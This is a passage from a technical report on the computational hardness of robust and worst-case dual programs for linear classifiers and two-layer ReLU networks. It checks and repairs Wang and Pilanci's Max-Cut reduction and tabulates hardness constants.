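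Finding the shortest vector in a convex set is a convex program, but finding the longest means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. For the usual norms, however, the maximum has a closed form. Let S = Σ_i λ_i. As in the best-case dual with equal radii, the perturbations can add any vector V with ‖V‖ ≤ rS to X'λ.

- For an ℓ2 ball, the worst V points along X'λ, and the constraint becomes ‖X'λ‖₂ + rS ≤ 1.
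- For an ℓ∞ ball, the worst V adds rS to the absolute value of every coordinate of X'λ. The constraint says that the vector with entries |(X'λ)_j| + rS has length at most 1.

Both are second-order cone constraints, so the additive worst-case dual is easy to solve for these two norms. In the ℓ2 case we can solve it by hand. Let γ = 1/‖w_M‖₂, where w_M is the ordinary max-margin solution. The smallest value of ‖X'λ‖₂ for a given S is γS, so the constraint allows S up to 1/(γ + r). Robust training has the value 1/(γ − r), by the rescaling formula of Salehi and Hassibi. The values differ because robust training moves every example towards the boundary by r, while the worst-case dual moves every example away from it by r.

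A worst case in the dual is therefore not enough to make a problem hard, because the shape of the perturbation set also matters. If the allowed perturbations form a slanted box instead of a cube, the adversary can still maximise a linear function over it easily, so robust training stays easy. But finding the longest vector in a slanted box means maximising a general convex quadratic over a cube, which is NP-hard.

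### A worst case in the dual is a best case in the primal

To see what the worst-case dual means for a learner, let C_i be the set of possible values of y_i(x_i + δ_i), and let h_i(w) be the largest value of w·z over z in C_i, which is the best score any perturbation can give example i. For a norm ball of radius r, h_i(w) is y_i w·x_i + r‖w‖∗, whereas robust training subtracts the r‖w‖∗ term.

Suppose the learner may use several weight vectors w_1, …, w_m, may choose the most favourable perturbations separately for each one, and may add up the scores:

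minimise Σ_k ‖w_k‖₂ subject to Σ_k h_i(w_k) ≥ 1 for every i.

This program has the same value as the worst-case dual. The proof uses the fact that a vector's length is its largest inner product with any u satisfying ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1. The worst-case constraint is therefore equivalent to Σ_i λ_i h_i(u) ≤ 1 for every such u. Let λ = Sμ, where the weights μ_i are non-negative and add up to 1. The best μ minimizes the maximum of Σ_i μ_i h_i(u) over these u. If that smallest maximum is s, the worst-case dual has value 1/s.

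Suppose the learner has a total length T to divide among directions u_k in proportions p_k, so that w_k = T p_k u_k. Example i then has the score T Σ_k p_k h_i(u_k), and the learner maximizes the lowest score. This is a zero-sum game in which the learner mixes directions, an opponent mixes examples, and the payoff is h_i(u). By the minimax theorem, the best lowest score the learner can guarantee is exactly Ts, with the same s as before. Reaching a score of 1 on every example therefore takes a total length of 1/s. If s = 0, both values are infinite. Each direction gives a list of n scores, and any weighted average of such lists can be written as a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them, so n + 1 weight vectors are enough.

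The learner may need more than one weight vector to minimize the total length. Suppose the data contain a single point x = 1 on a line, included once with each label, and let r = 2. The values of y_i x_i are 1 and −1, so ordinary training is impossible. A single weight w gives the best-case scores w + 2|w| and −w + 2|w|. The smaller score is |w|, so the learner needs |w| = 1 to bring both scores to at least 1. With the two weights 1/4 and −1/4, each example gets 0.75 from one weight and 0.25 from the other, for a score of 1, and the total length is only 0.5. The worst-case dual also has the value 0.5, which matches the formula 1/(γ + r) with γ = 0.

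This gap between one weight vector and several is consistent with Beck and Ben-Tal's theorem. If we treat the max-margin dual as the problem to be made robust, its constraint function ‖Σ_i λ_i y_i(x_i + δ_i)‖₂ − 1 is convex in the perturbations, not concave, so the theorem guarantees only that the value of the worst-case dual is at most that of best-case training with one weight vector.

Best-case training with one weight vector is also non-convex. Beck and Ben-Tal show this for a linear program with ℓ∞ uncertainty of size ρ. The constraint a·x ≤ b becomes ã·x − ρ‖x‖₁ ≤ b, where ã is the nominal value of a, and subtracting the norm makes the program non-convex. If every variable must be non-negative, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and the program becomes linear again, but with ℓ2 uncertainty it remains non-convex even then.

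Some researchers want best-case perturbations for their own sake. Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning*, argue that a learner with noisy data may benefit from assuming that the true points are easier to fit than the recorded ones. They show that an existing method for noisy data, the Total Support Vector Classifier of Bi and Zhang, makes this assumption. Their own algorithm first solves the problem with no favourable perturbation, then alternates between finding the perturbation that most helps the current solution and solving the problem again with that perturbation fixed. Each step is convex, and Norton and colleagues report good solutions after a few rounds, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

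### Reweighting the examples

The version of the worst-case dual that leads to Max-Cut uses a different set of perturbations. Let the adversary multiply each example by a number z_i between 0 and 1:

maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0, subject to max over z in [0, 1]^n of ‖X'diag(λ)z‖₂ ≤ 1.

Here diag(λ) is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, so X'diag(λ)z = Σ_i λ_i y_i (z_i x_i). Each x_i moves to z_i x_i, along the ray from the origin through x_i. The example stays in place when z_i = 1 and moves to the origin when z_i = 0. No fixed radius r limits the movement, and an example far from the origin can move farther than one close to it.

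Robust linear training against the same perturbations is impossible because the adversary can move any example to the origin, where every w gives a score of 0. If the adversary can only choose z_i between 1 − ρ and 1, for some ρ < 1, robust training is possible but trivial. The worst choice is always z_i = 1 − ρ, so the solution is the ordinary max-margin w divided by 1 − ρ. Rescaling the examples therefore does not make training computationally hard when the worst case is in the primal.

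In the dual, the set C_i is the segment from the origin to y_i x_i. The best score on this segment is y_i w·x_i if that number is positive and 0 otherwise, so h_i(w) = max{0, y_i w·x_i}. The theorem about several weight vectors then gives the primal of the reweighting program:

minimise Σ_k ‖w_k‖₂ subject to Σ_k max{0, y_i w_k·x_i} ≥ 1 for every i.

The learner has several linear models, and each one's weight vector helps the examples it labels correctly without hurting the others. This program has a solution for any data without a point at the origin, even if no single w separates the data, because the learner can use a separate weight vector y_i x_i/‖x_i‖₂² for each example.

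For example, let x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), both labelled +1. Ordinary max-margin training gives w = (1, 2), which has length 2.236 because the two points lie at an obtuse angle and a single w must satisfy both margin constraints. With two models, the learner can use x_1 for the first example and x_2 for the second, at a total length of 2. In the dual, λ = (1, 1) is feasible because x_1 and x_2 have length 1 and their sum, (0.4, 0.8), has length 0.894. Its objective value, Σ_i λ_i = 2, matches the total length of the two models, so 2 is optimal.

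In this example the adversary does more harm to the dual by removing one point than by keeping both. In general, the maximum over z lies at a corner of the cube, so the constraint requires that

‖Σ_{i in A} λ_i y_i x_i‖₂ ≤ 1 for every subset A of the examples.

For fixed z, the length of X'diag(λ)z is convex in λ, so the reweighting program is convex. But it has 2^n constraints, and checking whether a given λ satisfies them means maximising a convex quadratic over a cube.

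### The same program as the dual of a ReLU network

Wang and Pilanci arrive at the reweighting program from neural networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, turns an input t into max{0, t}, which we write as (t)_+. A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j (u_j·x)_+,

where u_j holds the input weights of unit j and a_j is its output weight. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, here half the sum of all the squared weights. Max-margin training minimises ½ Σ_j (‖u_j‖₂² + a_j²) subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example.

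The penalty has the same minimum as the total length Σ_k ‖w_k‖₂. Multiplying u_j by a positive number c and dividing a_j by c leaves f unchanged. The c that minimizes the penalty makes ‖u_j‖₂ equal to |a_j|, and the penalty for the unit is then |a_j|‖u_j‖₂. If we put w_j = |a_j|u_j, the unit contributes (w_j·x)_+ to f with a plus or minus sign and adds ‖w_j‖₂ to the penalty. When all labels are +1, units with a minus sign can only lower the scores, so we can drop them, which leaves the primal of the reweighting program.

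For general labels, Wang and Pilanci state the dual of max-margin training as

maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0, subject to |Σ_i λ_i y_i (u·x_i)_+| ≤ 1 for every u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1.

In the paper, λ_i has the sign of y_i, so the objective is λ'y. The network and this dual have the same optimal value if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden units always suffice. The term (u·x_i)_+ is the maximum of z_i u·x_i over z_i in [0, 1]. When all labels are +1, maximising over u therefore turns the sum into the length of X'diag(λ)z, and the constraint becomes that of the reweighting program.

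The paper also makes the learner's several models explicit through a gated ReLU network, in which a separate vector determines which examples a unit applies to, so the subset does not depend on the weights. For a given list of subsets, the learner minimises the total length of one linear model per subset, where each model scores only the examples in its subset. The dual then imposes the norm constraint only for the listed subsets. In the two-point example with both labels +1, listing only the full set {1, 2} gives ordinary max-margin training and the value 2.236. Adding {1} and {2} to the list lowers the value to 2.

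For a given direction u, the best subset contains the examples with y_i u·x_i > 0, so the list only needs subsets on one side of a plane through the origin. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) bounds the number of these subsets by 2k(e(n − 1)/k)^k, where k is the rank of the data matrix. For n = 100 and k = 2, this is about 72,000, compared with 2^100 subsets in total. The number of constraints is therefore polynomial in n for a fixed rank, and any hardness must come from data whose rank grows.

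### Mixed labels and the distance between two zonotopes

When both labels occur, the sum inside the ReLU dual has positive and negative terms that can cancel. Lemma 1 of Wang and Pilanci turns the constraint into two max-min problems. Let b hold a number in [0, 1] for each positive example and c a number in [0, 1] for each negative one, and define

P(b) = Σ λ_i b_i x_i over the positive examples, and N(c) = Σ λ_i c_i x_i over the negative ones.

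The lemma states that the largest value of |Σ_i λ_i y_i (u·x_i)_+| over ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 is the larger of

max over b of min over c of ‖P(b) − N(c)‖₂ and max over c of min over b of ‖P(b) − N(c)‖₂.

To prove this, fix u. Because each λ_i is non-negative, the positive examples contribute the maximum of u·P(b) over b, and the negative ones subtract the maximum of u·N(c) over c. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negative, so

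Σ_i λ_i y_i (u·x_i)_+ = max over b of min over c of u·(P(b) − N(c)).

We next maximise over u, and we can swap this maximum with the one over b. For fixed b, the expression is linear in u and linear in c, and both range over compact convex sets. By the minimax theorem, we can therefore move the maximum over u inside the minimum over c, where it equals ‖P(b) − N(c)‖₂. This gives the max-min problem with b on the outside. Because of the absolute value, we also need the maximum of the negated sum, and the same argument with the two classes exchanged gives the other problem.

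The lemma is false without the condition λ_i ≥ 0, which the proof uses but the printed statement omits. One counterexample has two positive examples on a line, x = 1 and x = −1, with multipliers 1 and −1. The sum is (u)_+ − (−u)_+ = u, which is at most 1 in absolute value, but P(b) = b_1 + b_2 can reach 2. The omission is harmless here because the dual program imposes the condition. One displayed step of the published proof also has a plus sign where it should have a minus.

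The lemma has a geometric reading. As b varies, P(b) fills a zonotope, which is the image of a cube under a linear map, or equivalently a sum of line segments, in this case the segments from the origin to λ_i x_i. The points N(c) fill another zonotope. Each max-min problem computes the greatest distance from a point of one zonotope to the other zonotope. The larger of these two distances is the Hausdorff distance, so the dual constraint requires the Hausdorff distance between the zonotopes to be at most 1.

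If all labels are +1, the zonotope of the negative examples is just the origin, and the Hausdorff distance is the length of the longest vector in the zonotope of the positive examples. For x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (−0.6, 0.8) with λ = (1, 1), the positive zonotope is a parallelogram with corners at the origin, x_1, x_2 and (0.4, 0.8). Its longest vectors are x_1 and x_2, which have length 1.

On a line, let x = 2 have label +1 and x = 1 have label −1. The zonotopes are the intervals [0, 2λ_1] and [0, λ_2], and their Hausdorff distance is |2λ_1 − λ_2|. At λ = (1, 1), one max-min problem has value 1 and the other has value 0, so checking only one of them could miss a violation. When λ = (t, 2t), the intervals are equal for every t, so the dual value is infinite. A ReLU network of this kind has no intercept, so doubling x doubles its output, and it cannot give the two points different signs.

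The inner minimum in each problem is easy to compute because finding the nearest point of a zonotope is a convex quadratic program. The outer maximum has the same difficulty as before, because the distance from P(b) to a fixed convex set is convex in b. The worst b is therefore a corner of the cube, which selects a subset of the positive examples.

### How far this applies to robust linear training

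Wang and Pilanci study ordinary training of ReLU networks with weight decay, with no adversary or perturbation radius. One can interpret the constraint of their dual as a worst case over reweighted examples. This interpretation is mathematically correct when all labels are +1, but it gives a linear dual in which the perturbations help the learner.

The interpretation also depends on how one treats the labels. For a linear classifier, replacing an example (x_i, −1) by (−x_i, +1) changes nothing, because both give the same score. For a ReLU network it can change the answer, because (u·x)_+ and (−u·x)_+ are different functions. The two points x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (−0.6, 0.8) give these values:

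| Program | Both labels +1 | x_1 labelled +1, x_2 labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear max-margin | 2.236 | 1.118 |
| Reweighting program | 2 | 1.118 |
| ReLU max-margin | 2 | 2 |

With mixed labels, the linear classifier (1, −0.5) classifies both points correctly, while the network needs a separate unit for each point because a unit with a positive output weight never gives a negative output. The reweighting program for a linear dataset therefore matches a ReLU network only after every negative example is negated and relabeled +1.

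Adversarial training of ReLU networks puts the perturbation in the primal, where it works against the learner. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, write the network as a set of linear models, each switched on for some of the examples. If θ_i is the sum of the models active at example i, the worst-case score is y_i θ_i·x_i − r‖θ_i‖∗. This is the formula for a robust linear classifier, with a separate weight vector for each example. The norm term lowers the score, which reweighting in the dual never does. The convex program also needs constraints that stop a perturbation from switching any model on or off. Bai and colleagues, who introduced this approach, show that the program gives an upper bound on the true adversarial training problem.

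No published theorem seems to state the hardness of the reweighting program as a result about robust linear training. When each example has its own perturbation, the literature on linear classifiers suggests that training is tractable. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), for instance, describes finding the maximally robust linear classifier as a robust optimisation problem that one can reduce and solve efficiently. Wang and Pilanci's theorem alone therefore does not establish that robust linear training is NP-hard. That claim also needs a proof that the intended training problem has the reweighting program as its dual.

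## Reducing Max-Cut to the worst-case dual, and checking the published proof

When the perturbations form a slanted box, we can reduce Max-Cut to the worst-case dual with one training example and one call to the supposed algorithm. Reducing Max-Cut to the reweighting program takes more work, and the published proof of that program's hardness has a gap. The two reductions below and the checks of the published proof are original to this report.

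### A direct reduction with one training example

Let G be any graph, and give each edge an arbitrary direction. The vertex-edge incidence matrix has one row per vertex and one column per edge, with 1 where the edge starts at the vertex, −1 where it ends there and 0 elsewhere. For the triangle with edges 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3, the rows are (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1).

Append a 0 to each of these rows and let the results be the columns of a matrix B. If s has one entry per vertex, Bs has the entry s_u − s_v for each edge u→v and 0 in the last coordinate, so ‖Bs‖₂² = s'Ls. The training data consist of one example x, labelled +1, whose only non-zero coordinate is the last. The adversary may add rBs to x for any s in [−1, 1]^V. Since x is orthogonal to every perturbation,

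‖x + rBs‖₂² = ‖x‖₂² + r² s'Ls.

The largest value of s'Ls over the cube is 4M(G). The worst-case dual requires λ‖x + rBs‖₂ ≤ 1 for every s, so its value is

D = 1/√(‖x‖₂² + 4r²M(G)).

Solving for the cut gives M(G) = (1/D² − ‖x‖₂²)/(4r²), so an algorithm that computes D solves Max-Cut. For the triangle with ‖x‖₂ = 1 and r = 1/2, the dual value is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, and the formula gives (3 − 1)/1 = 2.

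Robust training on the same instance is easy. The adversary can lower the score w·x by at most r‖B'w‖₁, which a linear program can represent, and the solution is w = x/‖x‖₂². Every perturbation is orthogonal to x, so none changes the score of this w, and the value is 1/‖x‖₂ = 1 with or without the adversary.

One technical objection is that the vectors Bs do not fill the whole space, so they are not the unit ball of a norm. We can fix this by also letting the adversary add ηt, for any vector t in the cube [−1, 1]^(|E|+1) and a small η > 0. This lengthens the longest perturbed example by at most η√(|E| + 1). With ‖x‖₂ = 1 and r = 1/2, choosing η = 1/(4|E| + 4) keeps its squared length between 1 + M(G) and 2 + M(G), so rounding down still recovers M(G).

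The reduction also turns a good approximation of the dual into a good approximation of Max-Cut. Take r = 1/2, and suppose an algorithm with relative error ε returns a feasible λ ≥ (1 − ε)D. Then (1 − ε)²/λ² lies between (1 − ε)²(M(G) + ‖x‖₂²) and M(G) + ‖x‖₂². If ‖x‖₂ is very small, this number approximates M(G) to within a factor of (1 − ε)².

This reduction encodes the graph in the perturbation set and uses trivial training data. The reweighting program has a fixed perturbation set, because the adversary always multiplies each example by a number between 0 and 1, so to prove that program hard we have to encode the graph in the data.

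### The published theorem and its proof

Let F(λ) be the largest length of X'diag(λ)z over z in [0, 1]^n. The reweighting program maximises Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0 subject to F(λ) ≤ 1. It is the dual of max-margin training for a two-layer ReLU network when every label is +1. Theorem 3 of Wang and Pilanci states that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this dual with relative error ε ≤ 1 − √(83/84) (about 0.006).

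Wang and Pilanci cite Arora and others (1998) and Goemans and Williamson (1995) for the fact that approximating Max-Cut with relative error 1/83 in polynomial time would imply P = NP. Under their definition of relative error, the estimate q satisfies q ≤ maximum ≤ (1 + 1/83)q, so q is at least 83/84 of the maximum.

Suppose, as in the proof, that an algorithm returns a feasible λ with Σ_i λ_i ≥ (1 − ε)D, where D is now the optimal value of the reweighting program. Let f = F(λ), which is at most 1. Since F scales with λ, the vector λ/f is also feasible, so its objective value is at most D. This gives (1 − ε)D/f ≤ D, so f ≥ 1 − ε. With the stated ε, f² lies between 83/84 and 1.

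f² is the maximum of a quadratic form over {0, 1}^n, and adding one sign variable turns the form into one over ±1 variables. The paper calls the maximum a Max-Cut value, observes that 1 is within a factor of 84/83 of it, and concludes that the algorithm for the dual also solves Max-Cut with relative error 1/83.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

The bound on f is correct, but it concerns the wrong instance of Max-Cut. The matrix of the quadratic form is diag(λ)XX'diag(λ), which depends on the algorithm's output λ, and the proof gives no way to choose X so that this matrix becomes the Laplacian of a given graph. At an exact optimum, f is always 1, because otherwise we could scale λ up and improve the objective. The proof therefore estimates a quantity that is close to 1 for any data.

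A small graph shows the difference. Let G be the disjoint union of the complete bipartite graph K_{3,3}, which has nine edges, and a single edge. All ten edges can be cut at once, so M(G) = 10. Let X be the incidence matrix of G. The optimal λ is 0.236 on each vertex of K_{3,3} and 0.707 on the other two vertices, and the dual value is 2.828. In the matrix diag(λ)XX'diag(λ), each of the nine edges has weight 1/18 and the single edge has weight 1/2. The largest cut of this weighted graph is 9/18 + 1/2 = 1, which agrees with the proof but does not give the 10 we wanted.

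We can also test the argument on easy data. Suppose all labels are +1 and no two examples have a negative inner product. The longest sum then includes every example, so F(λ) = ‖X'λ‖₂ and the dual is an ordinary cone program. Wang and Pilanci prove this in Theorem 5, which gives an algorithm that solves such cases to any precision in polynomial time. If we use that algorithm in the proof of Theorem 3, each inequality still holds, and the same final step would give P = NP. The argument must therefore be missing a step that distinguishes hard data from easy data.

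### Repairing the theorem for the dual

The theorem itself is true, and we can prove it by calling the algorithm many times on rescaled versions of the same data. Let X be the incidence matrix of G, with a row x_v for each vertex v, and assume that G has no isolated vertices. Then XX' = L. If all the multipliers are 1, F(λ)² is the maximum of z'Lz over [0, 1]^V, so

F(1, …, 1) = √M(G).

We therefore want the value of F at one particular point, but the algorithm gives us only approximate maximisers of Σ_v λ_v over the feasible set K = {λ ≥ 0 : F(λ) ≤ 1}. Two properties of K let us determine that value from these maximisers.

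First, we can change the objective by rescaling the data. Let c be a vector of positive weights that add up to 1, and run the algorithm on the rows x_v/c_v. If it returns μ, set λ_v = μ_v/c_v. Then μ_v x_v/c_v = λ_v x_v, so λ is in K, and Σ_v μ_v = Σ_v c_v λ_v = c·λ. If h(c) is the maximum of c·λ over K, the λ we obtain therefore satisfies c·λ ≥ (1 − ε)h(c).

Second, K is closed under decreasing λ. If λ is in K and 0 ≤ λ' ≤ λ, the adversary can reproduce any reweighting of λ' by choosing smaller values of z against λ, so F(λ') ≤ F(λ).

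These properties give a formula for the largest cut:

1/√M(G) = the minimum of h(c) over all c ≥ 0 with Σ_v c_v = 1.

The value h(c) is never smaller than the left side, because the vector with every entry 1/√M(G) is in K and has c·λ = 1/√M(G). For the other direction, take any t > 1/√M(G). The vector (t, …, t) lies outside the convex set K, so a hyperplane separates them, and some vector c satisfies c·λ < t Σ_v c_v for every λ in K. We can replace any negative entries of c with 0, because setting the matching entries of λ to 0 leaves λ in K, and removing negative entries of c only increases the right side. Scaling c to have sum 1 then gives h(c) < t.

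It remains to minimise h, which is a convex function because it is a maximum of linear functions. The ellipsoid method does this by keeping an ellipsoid that contains all the candidates and repeatedly discarding about half of it. For a given threshold t, we look for a c with h(c) < t:

1. Take the centre c of the current ellipsoid. If it violates c ≥ 0, use that constraint to discard half of the ellipsoid. Otherwise, call the algorithm on the rows x_v/c_v to get a point λ in K.
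2. If c·λ ≥ t, any c' with h(c') < t must satisfy c'·λ < t. This inequality excludes c and about half of the ellipsoid, so we continue with the other half.
3. If c·λ < t, then h(c) < t/(1 − ε), and the search for this t succeeds.

If the remaining volume becomes too small without a success, then up to a negligible error no c has h(c) < t, and so 1/√M(G) ≥ t. Repeating the search for different thresholds produces two values t₁ < t₂, as close together as we like, such that t₁ fails and t₂ succeeds. Then

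(1 − ε)/t₂ < √M(G) ≤ 1/t₁.

This gives √M(G) to within a factor of 1 − ε, up to an arbitrarily small error, and M(G) to within (1 − ε)². The rescaling works only if every c_v is positive, so we restrict the search to weights above a tiny positive bound. This changes the minimum by a negligible factor, because h(c) is at least 1/√|E| everywhere and no λ_v in K exceeds 1. The same bounds keep the number of steps polynomial.

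In the ten-edge example, equal weights c_v = 1/8 give h(c) = 2.828/8 = 0.354, so a single call proves only that M(G) ≥ 1/0.354² = 8. h(c) is smallest when c_v is 0.15 for the six vertices of the bipartite part and 0.05 for the other two. At these weights, h(c) = 0.316 = 1/√10, which gives the correct cut value, 1/h(c)² = 10. The maximising λ also has the same value on every vertex, so the weighted graph in the published proof is a multiple of G.

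### The hinge loss and other losses

Theorem 3 also covers the hinge loss, whose dual adds an upper limit C on each multiplier λ_i. Wang and Pilanci choose C larger than every entry of the optimal λ, so the limit doesn't affect the optimum. This step is sound, but the optimal λ isn't known in advance. Setting C = 1/min_i ‖x_i‖₂ avoids the problem. If the adversary keeps only example i, the constraint F(λ) ≤ 1 requires λ_i‖x_i‖₂ ≤ 1, so every feasible λ already satisfies λ_i ≤ C. The repaired theorem therefore extends to the hinge loss.

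The extension to general losses covers much less than it seems to. In the dual, a loss ℓ replaces Σ_i λ_i with Σ_i g(λ_i), where g is a concave function determined by ℓ. The theorem assumes that g(aλ) ≥ a g(λ) for all a > 1. But if the loss has infimum 0, then g(0) = 0, and concavity gives the opposite inequality, g(aλ) ≤ a g(λ). Both can hold only if g is linear, which gives the hard margin constraint, or if the loss is constant. For the logistic loss, g(0.5) = 0.693 and g(1) = 0, so the condition fails at a = 2 and the theorem as stated does not apply to logistic training.

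### The theorem about training the network

The main result in the abstract of Wang and Pilanci's paper is about training the network, not about the dual. They state in Theorem 4 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm trains the network to within a relative error of √(84/83) − 1, or about 0.006.

The proof starts from an approximately optimal network and lists the sets of examples on which its hidden units are active. Keeping only the dual constraints for these sets gives a restricted dual with a larger feasible region and an optimal value of at most (1 + ε)D. If λ* is the optimum of the full dual and a is the largest length it produces on the listed sets, then λ*/a is feasible for the restricted dual, so a ≥ 1/(1 + ε). The paper then treats a² as an approximate solution of Max-Cut.

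This is the same gap as before. The Max-Cut problem uses the matrix built from λ*, and its value is 1 by construction. The proof's claim that a² can be computed in polynomial time also has a practical problem, because computing a² requires λ*, which the training algorithm does not provide. Both proofs have this form in the November 2023 version.

The repair for the dual does not carry over directly. On the rows x_v/c_v, the optimal training value is h(c), so an approximately trained network gives an upper estimate of h(c) to within a factor of 1 + ε. The ellipsoid method also needs a point λ in K to decide which half of the ellipsoid to discard, and the network does not provide one. Solving the dual restricted to the network's active sets produces a λ, but this λ may violate the constraint on sets the network does not use, in which case the method could discard the half that contains the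 solution.

Training to high precision is nevertheless NP-hard. Khot and Naor (2011), in *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization*, quote the standard result that we can minimise a linear function over a bounded convex set if we can test membership to any precision, where the running time may grow with the number of digits. An algorithm that trains to k correct digits in time polynomial in k and the size of the data would let us test membership in the set of pairs (c, u) with h(c) ≤ u and u below some fixed bound. We could then minimise u over this set, and the minimum is 1/√M(G).

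For a constant relative error, the difficulty is to find the right weights c. Suppose a network trained on the rows x_v/c_v has total length p, where w_j is the weight vector of hidden unit j and A_j is the set of vertices on which it is active. The margin constraints say that Σ_j max{0, w_j·x_v} ≥ c_v for each v. Adding them over all the vertices gives

1 ≤ Σ_j w_j·(Σ_{v in A_j} x_v) ≤ p × the largest ‖Σ_{v in A_j} x_v‖₂.

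The squared length of Σ_{v in A_j} x_v is the number of edges between A_j and the other vertices. At least one hidden unit therefore gives a cut of 1/p² edges or more. If c minimises h, this cut has at least M(G)/(1 + ε)² edges, so a network trained on the right data would approximately solve Max-Cut. In the ten-edge example with equal weights, the guarantee is only 8 edges. Theorem 4 may well be true, but a proof would need a way to find good weights from training values alone, or a family of graphs for which we already know good weights.

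### How much error the limits for Max-Cut exclude

The constant 83/84 is out of date. Because the repaired reduction estimates M(G) to within (1 − ε)², a stronger hardness result for Max-Cut proves the dual hard for larger ε. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) cites Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut to any factor larger than 16/17, about 0.941. Håstad's proof starts from systems of linear equations modulo 2, with three variables per equation, and uses a construction by Trevisan and others to translate each equation into a small graph. The factor 16/17 makes the dual NP-hard for every ε below 1 − √(16/17), which is about 0.030, five times the published value.

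The best known algorithm for Max-Cut, by Goemans and Williamson, guarantees an approximation factor of about 0.87856. It is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do better. O'Donnell gives the example of graphs whose largest cut contains 90% of the edges. In such graphs, finding a cut with slightly more than 87.5% of the edges is NP-hard, and the Goemans-Williamson algorithm finds one with about 79.5%, but as of 2014 nobody knew whether finding 80% was easy or hard.

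The Unique Games Conjecture, if true, would settle the question. It concerns systems of equations of the form x_i − x_j = c_ij modulo a prime p. In Khot and Naor's formulation, for any small tolerance, such as 1%, there is a prime p for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture implies that approximating Max-Cut to a ratio above 0.87856 is NP-hard. The dual would then be hard for every ε below about 0.063, even on data built from graphs.

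The conjecture is much less certain than P ≠ NP. Martinsson (2024), in *On the NP-Hardness Approximation Curve for Max-2Lin(2)*, reports no consensus on whether it is true. The proof of a closely related statement, the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture, supports it. The existence of subexponential, though not polynomial, algorithms for unique games counts against it.

### General quadratic forms

For arbitrary training data, which need not come from a graph, the limit is stronger and does not depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. The problem is to choose signs s_1, …, s_n that maximize the length of the vector Σ_i s_i v_i for given vectors v_1, …, v_n. Its squared length is s'Qs, where Q is the matrix of inner products v_i·v_j. Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that s'Qs is never negative, and every positive semidefinite matrix is the matrix of inner products of some set of vectors.

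Max-2Lin(2), a slightly more general problem than Max-Cut, gives a better bound. In this problem, some edges count when their endpoints are in different groups and others when their endpoints are in the same group. The first kind contributes (s_i − s_j)²/4 and the second contributes (s_i + s_j)²/4, so the total is still a positive semidefinite form. Martinsson computes a curve of hardness results for this problem. The point on the curve that gives the strongest bound on the approximation ratio matches Håstad's earlier result that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some assignment satisfies 3/4 of the constraints from instances where none satisfies more than 11/16, up to arbitrarily small errors. The ratio of these two fractions is 11/12, which excludes ε below 0.043.

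Briët and colleagues prove the best possible hardness limit for arbitrary positive semidefinite forms. They state it for a linear map with rows v_1, …, v_n, where the problem is to maximize Σ_i |v_i·a| over vectors a with ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1. Each absolute value is the larger of v_i·a and −v_i·a, so this is the maximum of (Σ_i s_i v_i)·a over signs s_i = ±1 and the same vectors a. For fixed signs, the best a points along Σ_i s_i v_i, so the maximum is the length of the longest signed sum, which is the quantity we need. Their Theorem 1.3 says that approximating this length to any factor greater than √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 is NP-hard. For the squared length, the factor is 2/π ≈ 0.637. Khot and Naor had earlier proved the same limit under the Unique Games Conjecture.

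The constant comes from the normal distribution. Briët and colleagues start from a labelling problem in which it is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling satisfies every constraint or every labelling satisfies only a small fraction. They represent each label by a vector with a single non-zero coordinate. The proof needs a norm that is large for these vectors and smaller for vectors of the same length spread over many coordinates. In the real case, the average of |±a_1 ± … ± a_n| over all patterns of signs is such a norm. If a has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the average is 1. If a has length 1 and no large coordinate, the signed sum is approximately a standard normal variable, so the average is close to √(2/π).

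To transfer this limit to the reweighting program, we must account for the adversary choosing numbers z_i between 0 and 1, whereas the theorem concerns signs. This difference did not matter for an incidence matrix, because the rows add up to zero. For arbitrary vectors, we include both v_i and −v_i as rows of X. If the adversary gives them weights z_i and z_i', they contribute (z_i − z_i')v_i, where z_i − z_i' can be any number in [−1, 1]. Therefore, when every multiplier equals 1, F is the length of the longest signed sum.

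The ellipsoid argument depends on graphs only for the bounds on its numerical range, and similar bounds hold for any non-zero rational vectors. An algorithm for the dual with relative error ε would thus find the length of the longest signed sum to within a factor of 1 − ε. By the theorem, this is NP-hard for every ε below 1 − √(2/π) ≈ 0.202. The direct reduction has the same limit on ε, because the columns of B can be any vectors.

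| Problem in the reduction | Largest factor not excluded | Assumption | Dual is hard for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut, as in Theorem 3 | 83/84 = 0.988 | P ≠ NP | 0.006 |
| Max-Cut, Håstad's limit | 16/17 = 0.941 | P ≠ NP | 0.030 |
| Max-2Lin(2) | 11/12 = 0.917 | P ≠ NP | 0.043 |
| Max-Cut, optimal limit | 0.87856 | Unique Games Conjecture | 0.063 |
| Positive semidefinite forms | 2/π = 0.637 | P ≠ NP | 0.202 |

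The last row makes Theorem 3 more than thirty times stronger than published. No better constant is possible, because Wang and Pilanci's algorithm achieves a relative error of 1 − √(2/π) on data with one label. *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (Frostig, 2014) improves the ratio for the quadratic form to 2/π plus a term of order 1/√n. This is consistent with the limit because the extra term vanishes as n grows.

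### Does it matter that all the labels are the same?

The hard datasets above contain only the label +1, which looks like a serious weakness because there are no classes to separate.

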